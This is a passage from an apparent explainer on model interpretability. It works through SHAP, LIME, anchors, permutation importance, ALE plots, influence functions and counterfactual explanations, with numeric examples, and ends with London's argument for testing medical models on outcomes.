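SHAP also gives each feature a number, but it uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings when members contribute more together than they do separately. Each member's Shapley value is the amount they add to the winnings when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a model scores cases with neither feature A nor feature B at 10, those with only A at 30, those with only B at 40 and those with both at 100.

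| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| B, then A | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| **Average** | **40** | **50** |

The attributions are 40 for A and 50 for B. Together they account for the whole rise of 90, from 10 to 100.

On its own, A adds 20 and B adds 30, for a total of 50. The other 40 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally, so A gets 20 + 20 and B gets 30 + 20. The equal split is a convention, and it can't be seen in the final numbers. A model that scored 10 with neither, 50 with A alone, 60 with B alone and 100 with both would have no joint effect but would get the same attributions. Removing A when both are present would lower the score by 40 in that model and by 60 in the original one, so a person who read "A: 40" as the effect of removing A could be badly wrong.

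For any number of features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's score given only the features in S. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S are added before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, as in the table.

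Lundberg and Lee give three conditions that they think any such explanation should meet:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting score must add up to the model's prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

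They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result with formal definitions.

LIME satisfies missingness, but it can violate local accuracy, consistency or both because its weights come from a rule of thumb. In the example, suppose LIME uses one copy of each of the four versions, with a weight of 1 for the original, 1/3 for each version with one feature removed, and 1/9 for the version with both removed. The best-fitting sum then gives 50 to A and 60 to B. If all four versions have equal weight, it gives 40 and 50, as SHAP does, but it predicts a score of 90 for the original, which the model scores at 100. LIME's explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user has to choose.

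Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the same kind of fit produce the Shapley values. In their version, Kernel SHAP, a copy with s of its M features switched on has weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the sum to match the model in both cases.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

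Most models can't make a prediction when some inputs are missing, so SHAP has to fill in the gaps. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways. The interventional version keeps the known features fixed, fills in the others from all the data, and averages the predictions. The observational version does the same, but fills in the other features only from cases consistent with the known ones.

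The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose a table lists each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, and a model that uses only the kilograms predicts a risk of 10% for the average patient and 18% for a heavy patient. The interventional version assigns all 8 percentage points to kilograms and none to pounds, which correctly reflects what the model uses. The observational version assigns 4 points to each column, even though the model ignores pounds, because anyone who knows the weight in pounds also knows it in kilograms.

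The observational version therefore credits features for the information they carry, which might interest a researcher studying the disease but would be a poor way to check whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature. The interventional version, however, runs the model on impossible patients, such as one who weighs both 90 kilograms and 110 pounds. This doesn't matter if the model ignores the pounds, but a model that uses both columns might give any output for such a patient. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the observational way but often compute it as if the features were independent, which amounts to the interventional version. The proof of uniqueness doesn't settle which version to use, because it applies only after someone has chosen how to treat absent features.

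For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times its difference from the average, bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Suppose 30% of patients have had a seizure before. In a point score like 2HELPS2B, a past seizure would then get an attribution of 0.7 instead of the 1 point printed on the card, because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average patient. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers an additive model's own components. These checks are reassuring, but they concern models that people could read anyway.

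*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a version for models made of many decision trees, such as Epic's second sepsis model. An earlier method for explaining individual predictions from trees violated the consistency condition, so a feature's attribution could fall even when the feature became more important to the model.

### Anchors: a rule that nearly guarantees the answer

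A list of weights doesn't show which other cases it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead offers a rule, such as "if the applicant has no education beyond high school, the model will nearly always predict a low income, whatever else changes".

Two numbers describe the rule. Precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that still get the model's original answer. Coverage is the share of all altered cases that satisfy the rule. The user sets a minimum precision, and the program looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) gives a default error tolerance of 0.05, which means a minimum precision of 95%.

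In the earlier example, suppose a bank rejects anyone who scores above 50, and all four combinations of A and B are equally likely. The rule "A is present" has a precision of only 50%, because the bank rejects people with both features but not people with A alone. "B is present" also has a precision of 50%. "A and B are present" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. From this rule, the applicant learns that the rejection required both features, which the attributions of 40 and 50 did not show. If the bank lowered its threshold to 35, "B is present" would have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%.

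The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each condition that the case satisfies, and estimates the precision of every candidate from random samples (Yu, Liu and Zhang, *MAnchors*, 2025). If no candidate is precise enough, it keeps the most precise one and adds another condition. Longer rules tend to be more precise but cover fewer cases. When *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) applied anchors to health records, one condition was enough to explain a prediction of death, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22.

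The 0.96 applies to altered records. If the sampling changes each feature separately, many of those records may describe patients who could not exist, and the rule may be more or less reliable for real patients. Correlated features also make the choice of rule somewhat arbitrary, since two conditions that nearly always occur together may work equally well as anchors. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that, for text, the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

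The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists two other limits. Users have to divide continuous features such as age into ranges, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and the search sometimes finds no rule that is precise enough.

### Which features matter overall

LIME, SHAP and anchors explain one prediction at a time. A developer who wants to know what drives a model in general can use permutation importance. The program measures the model's error on a set of cases, shuffles one column so that each patient gets someone else's age, and measures the error again. The importance of age is the increase:

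importance of feature j = Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where L is the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the true outcome yᵢ. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

Correlated features are again the problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy in a table that also records sex will test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features of known weight. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of about 0.9. For random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, permutation importance ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 1.2. With independent features, all the rankings were right. They were also right for a linear model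 with correlated features, because a linear model extends a straight line into regions where it has no data, and the true relationship in this test was linear.

So permutation importance can exaggerate the importance of features that overlap with others. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling it only among similar cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, including Rudin, develop the idea of restricted shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). They predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and rescale the values to keep them within the range of the real data.

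This avoids most of the impossible patients, but it measures only what a feature adds beyond the others. In the table with two columns for weight, kilograms would score zero because pounds carry the same information, even though the model depends entirely on kilograms. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that restricted and unrestricted measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that features usually are highly correlated in practice. Readers therefore need to know which kind of importance score a developer is reporting.

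### How predictions change with one feature

Importance scores don't show whether a fast pulse raises or lowers the estimated risk, or where the change begins. A partial dependence plot does. To find its height at a pulse of 120, the program sets every patient's pulse to 120, leaves everything else alone, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

It repeats this for other values and joins the results into a curve. Plotting a separate curve for each patient can show when the feature affects people differently.

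Setting everyone's pulse to 120 creates unlikely patients too. Averaging only over patients whose pulse is near 120 avoids this, but those patients are also more likely to have a fever, so the curve would mix the effect of the fever with that of the pulse.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) solves this with accumulated local effects (ALE). The program divides pulse into narrow bands. For each patient with a pulse between 110 and 120, it runs the model once with the pulse set to 110 and once with it set to 120, and records the difference between the two predictions. The patient's temperature is the same in both runs, so its effect cancels out if the model adds the effects of pulse and temperature. The program averages the differences within each band, keeps a running total of these averages from the lowest band to the highest,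 and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

Apley tested both plots on 200 cases in which two features rose together and the true outcome was x₁ + x₂². He first fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because they relied on the tree's predictions where there were no data, while the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. He then generated 50 new data sets with random noise and fitted a neural network to each. ALE was close every time, but partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful.

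Borgonovo and colleagues include ALE among the methods still exposed to unrealistic cases, although its altered cases stay within one band of real ones. A single curve also can't show an interaction. If a model multiplies two features that are each zero on average, the partial dependence curve for either one is flat, as if the feature had no effect. The ALE curve is also flat if the features are independent, but it is a parabola if they are correlated. Apley advises against interpreting either curve on its own when interactions are strong. Both methods can plot the joint effect of a pair of features.

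### Surrogate trees

Someone who wants rules that describe a whole black-box model can train a decision tree to imitate it. They run the model on a large set of cases and fit the tree to the model's answers instead of the true outcomes. They can then measure how often the tree and the model agree on cases the tree has not seen.

Rudin's criticism applies most strongly to surrogate trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also wrote that global imitations are often either too complicated to read or too simple to represent the model, which was one reason they built LIME. When two features are correlated, the tree may split on either, and changing a few training cases can change which one it uses. The tree may therefore include a feature that the black box never uses, as happened with race in the linear imitation of COMPAS. A developer might still find a surrogate tree useful for deciding what to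 investigate, but it would be a weak basis for telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

### What the tools cost to run

All these tools work by running the model, so the number of runs largely determines how much computation they need. The table uses an example with 1,000 past patients, 20 features and 50 points on each partial dependence curve.

| Tool | What it explains | Runs of the model |
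|---|---|---|
| LIME, with 5,000 copies | One prediction | 5,000 |
| Exact SHAP, filling gaps from 100 patients | One prediction | About 105 million |
| Anchors | One prediction | No fixed number |
| Permutation importance, one shuffle | All 20 features | 21,000 |
| Partial dependence | One feature | 50,000 |
| ALE | One feature | 2,000 |
| Surrogate tree | The whole model | 1,000 |

Exact SHAP takes so much computation because 20 features form more than a million sets (2²⁰), and each additional feature doubles that number. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the sets. The difference in computation between partial dependence and ALE plots also grows quickly with the number of features plotted. For a pair of features, partial dependence needs 2,500 model runs per patient, while ALE needs four.

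The time a single run takes varies even more. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one from Inception, Google's image classifier. Yu and colleagues report that Anchors can take several hours for a single input in some settings. With a commercial language model, the user may also pay for every run. To reduce the number of runs, they store rough rules from earlier cases and adapt them to new ones. This made explaining Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, nearly nine times faster and required 87% fewer samples.

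### Where people use them now

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examined 30 recent surveys of explanation methods. The surveys covered more than 100 methods, but 91% of the methods appeared in fewer than ten surveys. LIME, SHAP, anchors, partial dependence and surrogate trees were among the few that appeared in at least ten. These counts show how much attention researchers give each method. There is much less evidence about how many banks or hospitals use the methods in live decisions.

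Sovrano and colleagues also rated the methods from 1 to 5. They gave exact SHAP a 5 both for including the features that matter and for leaving out those that don't, while LIME got a 2 for each and a 1 for stability. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments after reading the literature. They started from ChatGPT drafts and changed all of them. Günther and colleagues also count SHAP and anchors among the most popular tools for tabular data, but they argue that such explanations reveal little about a complex model unless the user already knows something about it.

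Researchers continue to apply the tools in medicine and elsewhere. Yu and colleagues cite studies that used anchors to examine a COVID-19 triage system and maps of vegetation. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) used ALE with a Cox model, which estimates how features change the rate of an event such as death. The paper divided each continuous feature into 20 bands and plotted the feature's contribution to the estimated rate on a logarithmic scale. BRP-GABLE is itself a rule-based method designed to be interpretable, so its developers used a model-agnostic plot even though they had no black box to explain.

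## The case for explaining by example

Supporters of explanation by example argue that people can check a past case more easily than a list of weights. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that a doctor may judge a diagnosis by how closely the patient's symptoms resemble known cases, and that a lawyer may predict a ruling from precedent. Engineers do much the same when they look up earlier failures of a part that has cracked. If a sepsis alert shows that a fast pulse added 0.4 to a patient's score, a doctor has no experience she can use to judge whether 0.4 is reasonable. If the alert came with the records of three past patients, she could read them and decide whether they resemble her patient.

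People also make mistakes when they reason from cases. The same paper warns that a doctor may confuse the chance of a symptom given a disease with the chance of the disease given the symptom. Suppose 3% of patients have sepsis, and 90% of those patients have a fever, compared with 20% of the rest. Only about 12% of patients with a fever then have sepsis, but seeing three such cases on a screen would lead a doctor to expect a much higher figure. The way the program picks cases therefore matters a lot.

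*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its users, distinguishes three kinds of example by their features and the model's predictions for them.

| Example | Features compared with the new case | Prediction compared with the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close | Same or different |
| Typical | Close or not | Same |
| Counterfactual | Close | Different |

Influential cases are another kind of example. They had an unusually large effect on the model during training, and they may look nothing like the new case.

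### Similar cases

The simplest method measures the distance between the new case and each past case, and gives the nearest past case, or the nearest few, as the explanation.

Which past case counts as nearest depends on how the distance d is defined. For example, a new patient might be 70 years old with a temperature of 39.5 °C, and the past patients might include a 71-year-old with 36.8 °C and a 64-year-old with 39.4 °C. Adding up the raw differences gives 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 for the 71-year-old and 6 + 0.1 = 6.1 for the 64-year-old, so the 71-year-old is nearest, despite having no fever. If the program first divides each difference by a typical spread, say 10 years and 0.5 °C, the distances become 5.5 and 0.8, and the feverish 64-year-old is nearest. A doctor would probably prefer the second answer, but only because she knows that fever matters more here than a few years of age.

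A nearest-neighbour model bases its prediction entirely on the cases shown on the screen. With any other model, choosing cases by the distance between raw features may pick out patients whom the model treats quite differently. In 1999, Caruana and colleagues suggested avoiding this by measuring distance between the quantities that a network computes in its middle layers, so that two patients are close if the network processes them in nearly the same way. But the doctor may see no resemblance between them, and she can't tell whether the network has picked up something subtle or something irrelevant.

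*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of methods that use real cases, notes that similar cases can give people confidence in a prediction or help explain a wrong one, but that they explain the model's behaviour only for cases close to the new one. A safety assessor who wants to know how the model behaves across a whole hospital needs a different kind of explanation.

### Typical cases and exceptions

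Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo introduced MMD-critic in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). The method summarises a data set with a few prototypes, which are typical cases, and a few criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

The user first chooses a measure of likeness, k, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For any case x the program can then compute

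gap(x) = average of k between x and all the cases − average of k between x and the prototypes

A large positive gap means that the data contain more cases like x than the prototypes suggest. A large negative gap means the opposite. The program looks for the prototypes that minimise

average gap over all the cases − average gap over the prototypes

which is the squared "maximum mean discrepancy" of the method's name. It then picks as criticisms the cases with the largest gaps in either direction, with an extra term that stops it from picking several that are nearly the same. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients are under 30 and none of the prototypes is. If likeness is 1 within an age group and 0 between groups, every young patient has a gap of 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 and is a candidate for criticism. Someone who saw only the prototypes might never learn that the hospital had treated young people.

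These examples describe the data and can be chosen without the model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) uses the same two words differently, for cases that the model predicts well and cases that it predicts badly. A patient can be a prototype under one definition but not the other, because a model may fail on someone who is entirely typical. An assessor who receives a list of prototypes should find out which definition the developer used. The list of badly predicted cases is more direct evidence of a model's weak points.

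### A network that compares patches of images

Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built comparison with training cases into the model itself in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network, ProtoPNet, learned to identify bird species from photographs, and it reaches an answer in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. The program compares these lists with the prototypes that it learned for each species, and keeps the closest patch for each prototype.
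3. It converts the squared distance d² between that patch and the prototype into a likeness score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. It multiplies each likeness score by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a likeness of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 10 gives 0.1. Suppose each of two species has one prototype for the head and one for the wing, all with a weight of 1. If the photograph scores 2.4 and 0.7 on the first species' prototypes and 0.7 and 0.1 on the second's, the totals are 3.1 and 0.8, so the network picks the first species. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so a person can look at the patch behind every number in the sum.

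Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations doesn't apply here, because the displayed scores are the ones the network adds up. However, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that two patches can be close in the network's internal numbers without looking alike to a person. Specially designed noise could make the network match a prototype to a part of the bird that looked nothing like it. Even JPEG compression, a common way of shrinking image files, could distort the matches. A radiologist who sees two similar shadows side by side would naturally assume that the network matched their shapes, when it may have matched the image quality of one scanner.

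Developers can make this less likely by training on noisy and compressed copies of each image. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) suggested checking for any remaining problem by changing the colour, shape or texture of a patch and measuring how far its likeness score falls. That would help the radiologist, but it adds an after-the-fact explanation to a model whose main attraction was that it didn't need one. As with the concept bottleneck models described earlier, people can follow ProtoPNet's last steps but have to take the first one on trust.

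### Influential cases

A developer who finds a wrong prediction may want to know which training cases caused it. The direct method is to remove each case in turn, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, which means training 20,000 models if there are 20,000 training cases.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. It estimates the effect of removing a case from calculations on the finished model:

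change in loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(new)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

n is the number of training cases, z is the case to remove, and L is the loss, as in permutation importance. The result is positive if z helped the model with the new case and negative if z harmed it. Koh and Liang's influence score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of giving z more weight. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses positive scores for cases that support a prediction, so readers need to check which convention a tool follows.

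Each factor does a separate job.

- ∇L(z), the gradient for the training case, records how strongly and in which direction z pulls on the numbers in the model. A case that the model already fits well hardly pulls at all, while an outlier pulls hard.
- H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance of the other cases. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves. Where many cases hold a number in place, the curve is steep and removing z moves that number very little.
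- ∇L(new) picks out the changes that matter for this prediction. If removing z alters only the way the model handles pregnancy, the effect on a male patient is zero.

For example, a hospital might use a very small model that predicts that everyone will stay 6 days, the average for 100 past patients. One of those patients stayed for 26 days. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the prediction minus the true value, and H is 1. For a new patient who stays 5 days, the estimated change in loss from removing the 26-day patient is (1/100) × (6 − 5) × 1 × (6 − 26) = −0.20. Retraining without that patient lowers the average to 5.80 days and the loss from 0.50 to 0.32, a change of −0.18. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a very small change.

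The training examples that most influence a prediction can be quite different from those most similar to the input. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some of the training images that made a particular 7 harder to recognise were 7s. A search for nearest neighbours would have counted every 7 as support. They also compared a neural network with a simpler model, both of which correctly identified a photograph of a fish. In the simpler model, a training image's influence fell with its distance from the photograph in raw pixels. In the neural network, distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

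In their most useful test for medicine, Koh and Liang deliberately put a fault in the data. They trained a logistic regression on records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under 10, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. They could not find the cause by reading the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they calculated influence for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other case.

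This result poses a difficulty for Rudin's position, because the model was of a type that people can read, yet reading it was not enough to find the fault. It is weaker evidence that influence functions would find an unknown fault, because Koh and Liang already knew that the model was failing on children and started with a child it had got wrong. A hospital would have to notice the errors first.

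### What the estimates measure in a deep network

The formula has a firm mathematical basis only for models like logistic regression, where the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects for a neural network, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its already trained state.

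Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They ranked training cases by estimated influence, ranked them again after retraining, and scored how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a small data set of iris flowers, the score for a tiny network was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a model small, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 units per layer to 50 cut the score from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it considerably. Accuracy also depended on the test case, so a developer who had checked the method on one patient could not assume it worked for the next.

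In reply, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that most of the disagreement comes from comparing the estimates with the wrong thing. They traced it mainly to three differences:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution that fits the data equally well, while the formula describes small movements around the existing one.
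- Developers add a damping term so that H⁻¹ exists, and this acts as a penalty for moving far from the existing model.
- Developers usually stop training a network before it has fully settled. Retraining then changes the model partly because it has had more training, which has nothing to do with the missing case.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which is the result of removing a case while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. Influence estimates matched this quantity much better across a wide range of tasks, and for most networks the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the three differences above.

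The answer is convincing for a developer who wants to find mislabelled records, because a rough guide to which records to inspect is enough. Koh and Liang had already shown this with spam filters. They flipped 10% of the labels and found that checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that the model fitted worst. But someone who asks whether a hospital's model would have made the same decision if it had been trained without a certain group of patients needs to know the effect of retraining, which the new quantity doesn't measure.

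The question of how a training case affected a model's output may not have a single answer. The starting numbers and the order of the cases are random, so the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the whole range of possible outputs would change if the training data changed. They find that some training cases change that range drastically without necessarily moving its average. They also derive influence functions from this framework without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, which gives the method a better justification for deep networks than it had in 2017.

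*MAGIC* (2025) sets a stricter standard for attribution, defining it as a function that predicts a model's output directly from the choice of training data. Anyone with enough computing power can test such a function by choosing a new set of training cases, writing down the prediction, retraining the model and comparing its output with the prediction. A claim that certain cases were "responsible" for an output is much harder to prove wrong. The problems that Basu and colleagues found remain, however. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the standard formula as well defined only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate.

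### Altered cases

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start with how an explanation can help people understand a decision that affects them, contest it or get a different one next time. A statement such as "you were refused because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan" can help with all three without describing the formula behind the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since drawn on the same idea.

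Finding such a statement resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the numbers in the model, while this search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the case. Write x for the applicant, x′ for the altered applicant, f for the model and y′ for the score needed. The program looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the required score, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second part keeps the altered applicant close to the real one. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

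d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies from person to person. A change of £1,000 counts for less if incomes vary a lot. Adding up plain differences instead of squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores −1 and is unsuccessful. Let the MAD be 8 for income and 5 for debt.

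| Counterfactual | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000, same debt | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
| Debt of £5,000, same income | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 5 / 5 = 1 |

Both statements are true, and the program will report the smaller debt because it is nearer. If other customers' debts varied less, with a MAD of 2.5, the distance for debt would be 2 and the program would report the higher income instead, even though the lender's rule had not changed. Under the same rule, with squared differences and the original MADs, it would report an income of about £33,900 and debts of about £6,950.

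Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grades, entrance test score and race. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. For one strong student, using an ordinary squared distance changed the earlier grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. Using the distance above left the grades unchanged and lowered the test score from 48 to 32.4.

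The network also gave black students lower predictions, and the counterfactuals for both black students in the examples changed their race to white, which is clear evidence that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race had no effect on their predictions. For example, a lender could truthfully send every customer a counterfactual about income while also using a forbidden feature.

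### Choosing among true answers

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) calls the abundance of counterfactuals a "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event. To address this, Wachter and colleagues propose giving people several different counterfactuals. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because the lender no longer has to guess which change the applicant would find easiest.

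Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. In a second experiment, on the risk of diabetes, the counterfactual for one woman was a two-hour insulin reading of 154.3, which would have given her a risk score of 0.51, but a patient cannot simply set her insulin level. Developers can forbid changes to features like age, but features also depend on each other. A better-paid job raises the applicant's income but also resets her time with her current employer, so a model that uses both might still refuse her.

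Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their records, where independence is a reasonable assumption. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that counterfactuals help people find errors well. They distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision in future, from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that someone revoke a past decision. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview has recourse, but she still can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

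In the loan example, suppose the applicant's debts were really £1,000 and a clerk typed an extra zero. Her true score is 3 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.8, so she should have been given the loan. If the lender tells her only that she needed an income of £40,000, she has no reason to suspect the figure for her debts. Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. The applicant could then enter £1,000 and see the decision change. Showing her the data the lender holds would be a simpler safeguard, but she would still need the model to find out whether the error had mattered.

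It is also unclear how far a single counterfactual applies. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative if people know only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its output has a slope at every point. Such a model could accept an income of £40,000 and refuse £41,000. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For the loan applicant, a monotonic constraint like those described earlier would be even more useful. If the lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, she knows that if £40,000 is enough, £41,000 is too.

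For images, the method needs more than a sensible distance measure. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for the smallest change to a photograph is essentially the same as the search attackers use to fool image classifiers. It tends to return changes that people can hardly see, which explain nothing to a doctor. Programs that generate realistic images can produce more meaningful changes, such as removing a visible shadow from a lung scan, but then the explanation also depends on what the program has learned.

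### Private records and trade secrets

Explanations that use real cases can expose the people in them. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this risk for any method that reveals data points. In Koh and Liang's hospital test, the explanation of a wrong prediction consists of four children's medical records. Removing the children's names might not be enough, since a rare combination of age, diagnosis and hospital can identify someone. Criticisms are especially worrying because they are cases chosen for being unusual.

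The risk depends on who sees the explanation. A developer who already has permission to work with the training data learns nothing new about the children, and the same may be true of a doctor who looks at her own hospital's records. Another patient who saw those records would learn private facts about the people in them. A lender or hospital can use invented cases instead, as Wachter's method does, but then the applicant or patient can't look up what really happened to someone similar.

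Invented cases pose a different risk, this time to the model's owner, because they can reveal how the model works. According to the privacy review, counterfactuals can help someone work out which changes to an input will alter the result. In the loan example, an applicant who knows that the rule is linear needs only the two counterfactuals in the table to reconstruct the lender's boundary between yes and no. Real models have many more features and would take many more questions to reconstruct, which is one reason to limit the number of tests that Huang and Grote would allow. But a lender that gives each customer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, gradually reveals its formula, and Rudin would presumably question why the lender doesn't publish it outright.

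### Use in medical imaging

Researchers have tested example-based explanations with clinicians much less often than feature attributions, which mark the important features or regions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Eleven used example-based explanations, while 37 used feature attributions. Counterfactuals appeared in five studies, and influence functions and ProtoPNet in two each. Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that most affected the prediction, appeared in 20.

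## The case for proving good outcomes instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients need an account of how a medical system works far less than they need proof that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. London thinks hospitals should judge machine learning models the same way, by testing whether they do more good than the alternatives. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes this as a consistency argument, because it holds models to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

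London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But in one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not, so researchers stopped the trial early.

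Doctors can't always explain their conclusions either. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. A hospital can at least test a model on thousands of cases and improve it. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless someone can show that patients gain enough in other ways to make up for the lost accuracy.

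London's argument depends on how little medicine knows about causes. He accepts that explanations are good evidence in structural engineering, where engineers can use the same calculation to predict how a bridge will behave under a load and to explain its design. His argument is therefore harder to extend from scans and blood tests to machines whose physics engineers understand well.

### Other reasons to put testing first

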